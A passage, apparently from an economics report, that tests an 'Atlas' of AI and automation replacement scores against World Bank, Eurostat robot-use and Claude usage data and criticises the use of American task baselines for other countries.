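| Percentage of firms using AI (Eurostat) | 11.7 | 10.8 | 19 of 23 |

The improvement comes from broad differences between countries. The World Bank survey includes both South Korea and Ethiopia, and a fixed score gives an industry the same value in both. Almost any measure that separated rich countries from poor ones could have improved on that. After the researchers removed the averages for each country, industry and business function, the Atlas scores explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation. The European test is harder to pass because its starting model already included readiness for AI, but it also did not support the finer differences between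 industries within a country.

Across 23 European countries, the scores for physical automation correlate fairly well (0.69) with the share of manufacturing firms that use industrial robots. This supports the general ranking of countries for physical automation, although firms can own robots without replacing much of their workers' labour.

Only one of the tests checks the replacement labels themselves. Garg and colleagues compared the labels with Anthropic's records of whether people hand work over to Claude or do it with Claude's help. People handed over more of the work where the Atlas had more replacement labels. The result was only just statistically significant, and it became too imprecise to interpret when they gave more weight to activities with more Claude use. Claude use also provides little evidence about payroll programs and factory machines, which matter more in the poorest countries.

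Worker surveys such as Eurofound's do not need American scores, but calculating a replaced share from their answers would require an earlier task list from each country. An American list is a poor substitute. If most people in a country get their first bank account on a phone, an American baseline would count the deposits and transfers handled by software as replaced work, even though local tellers never processed them.
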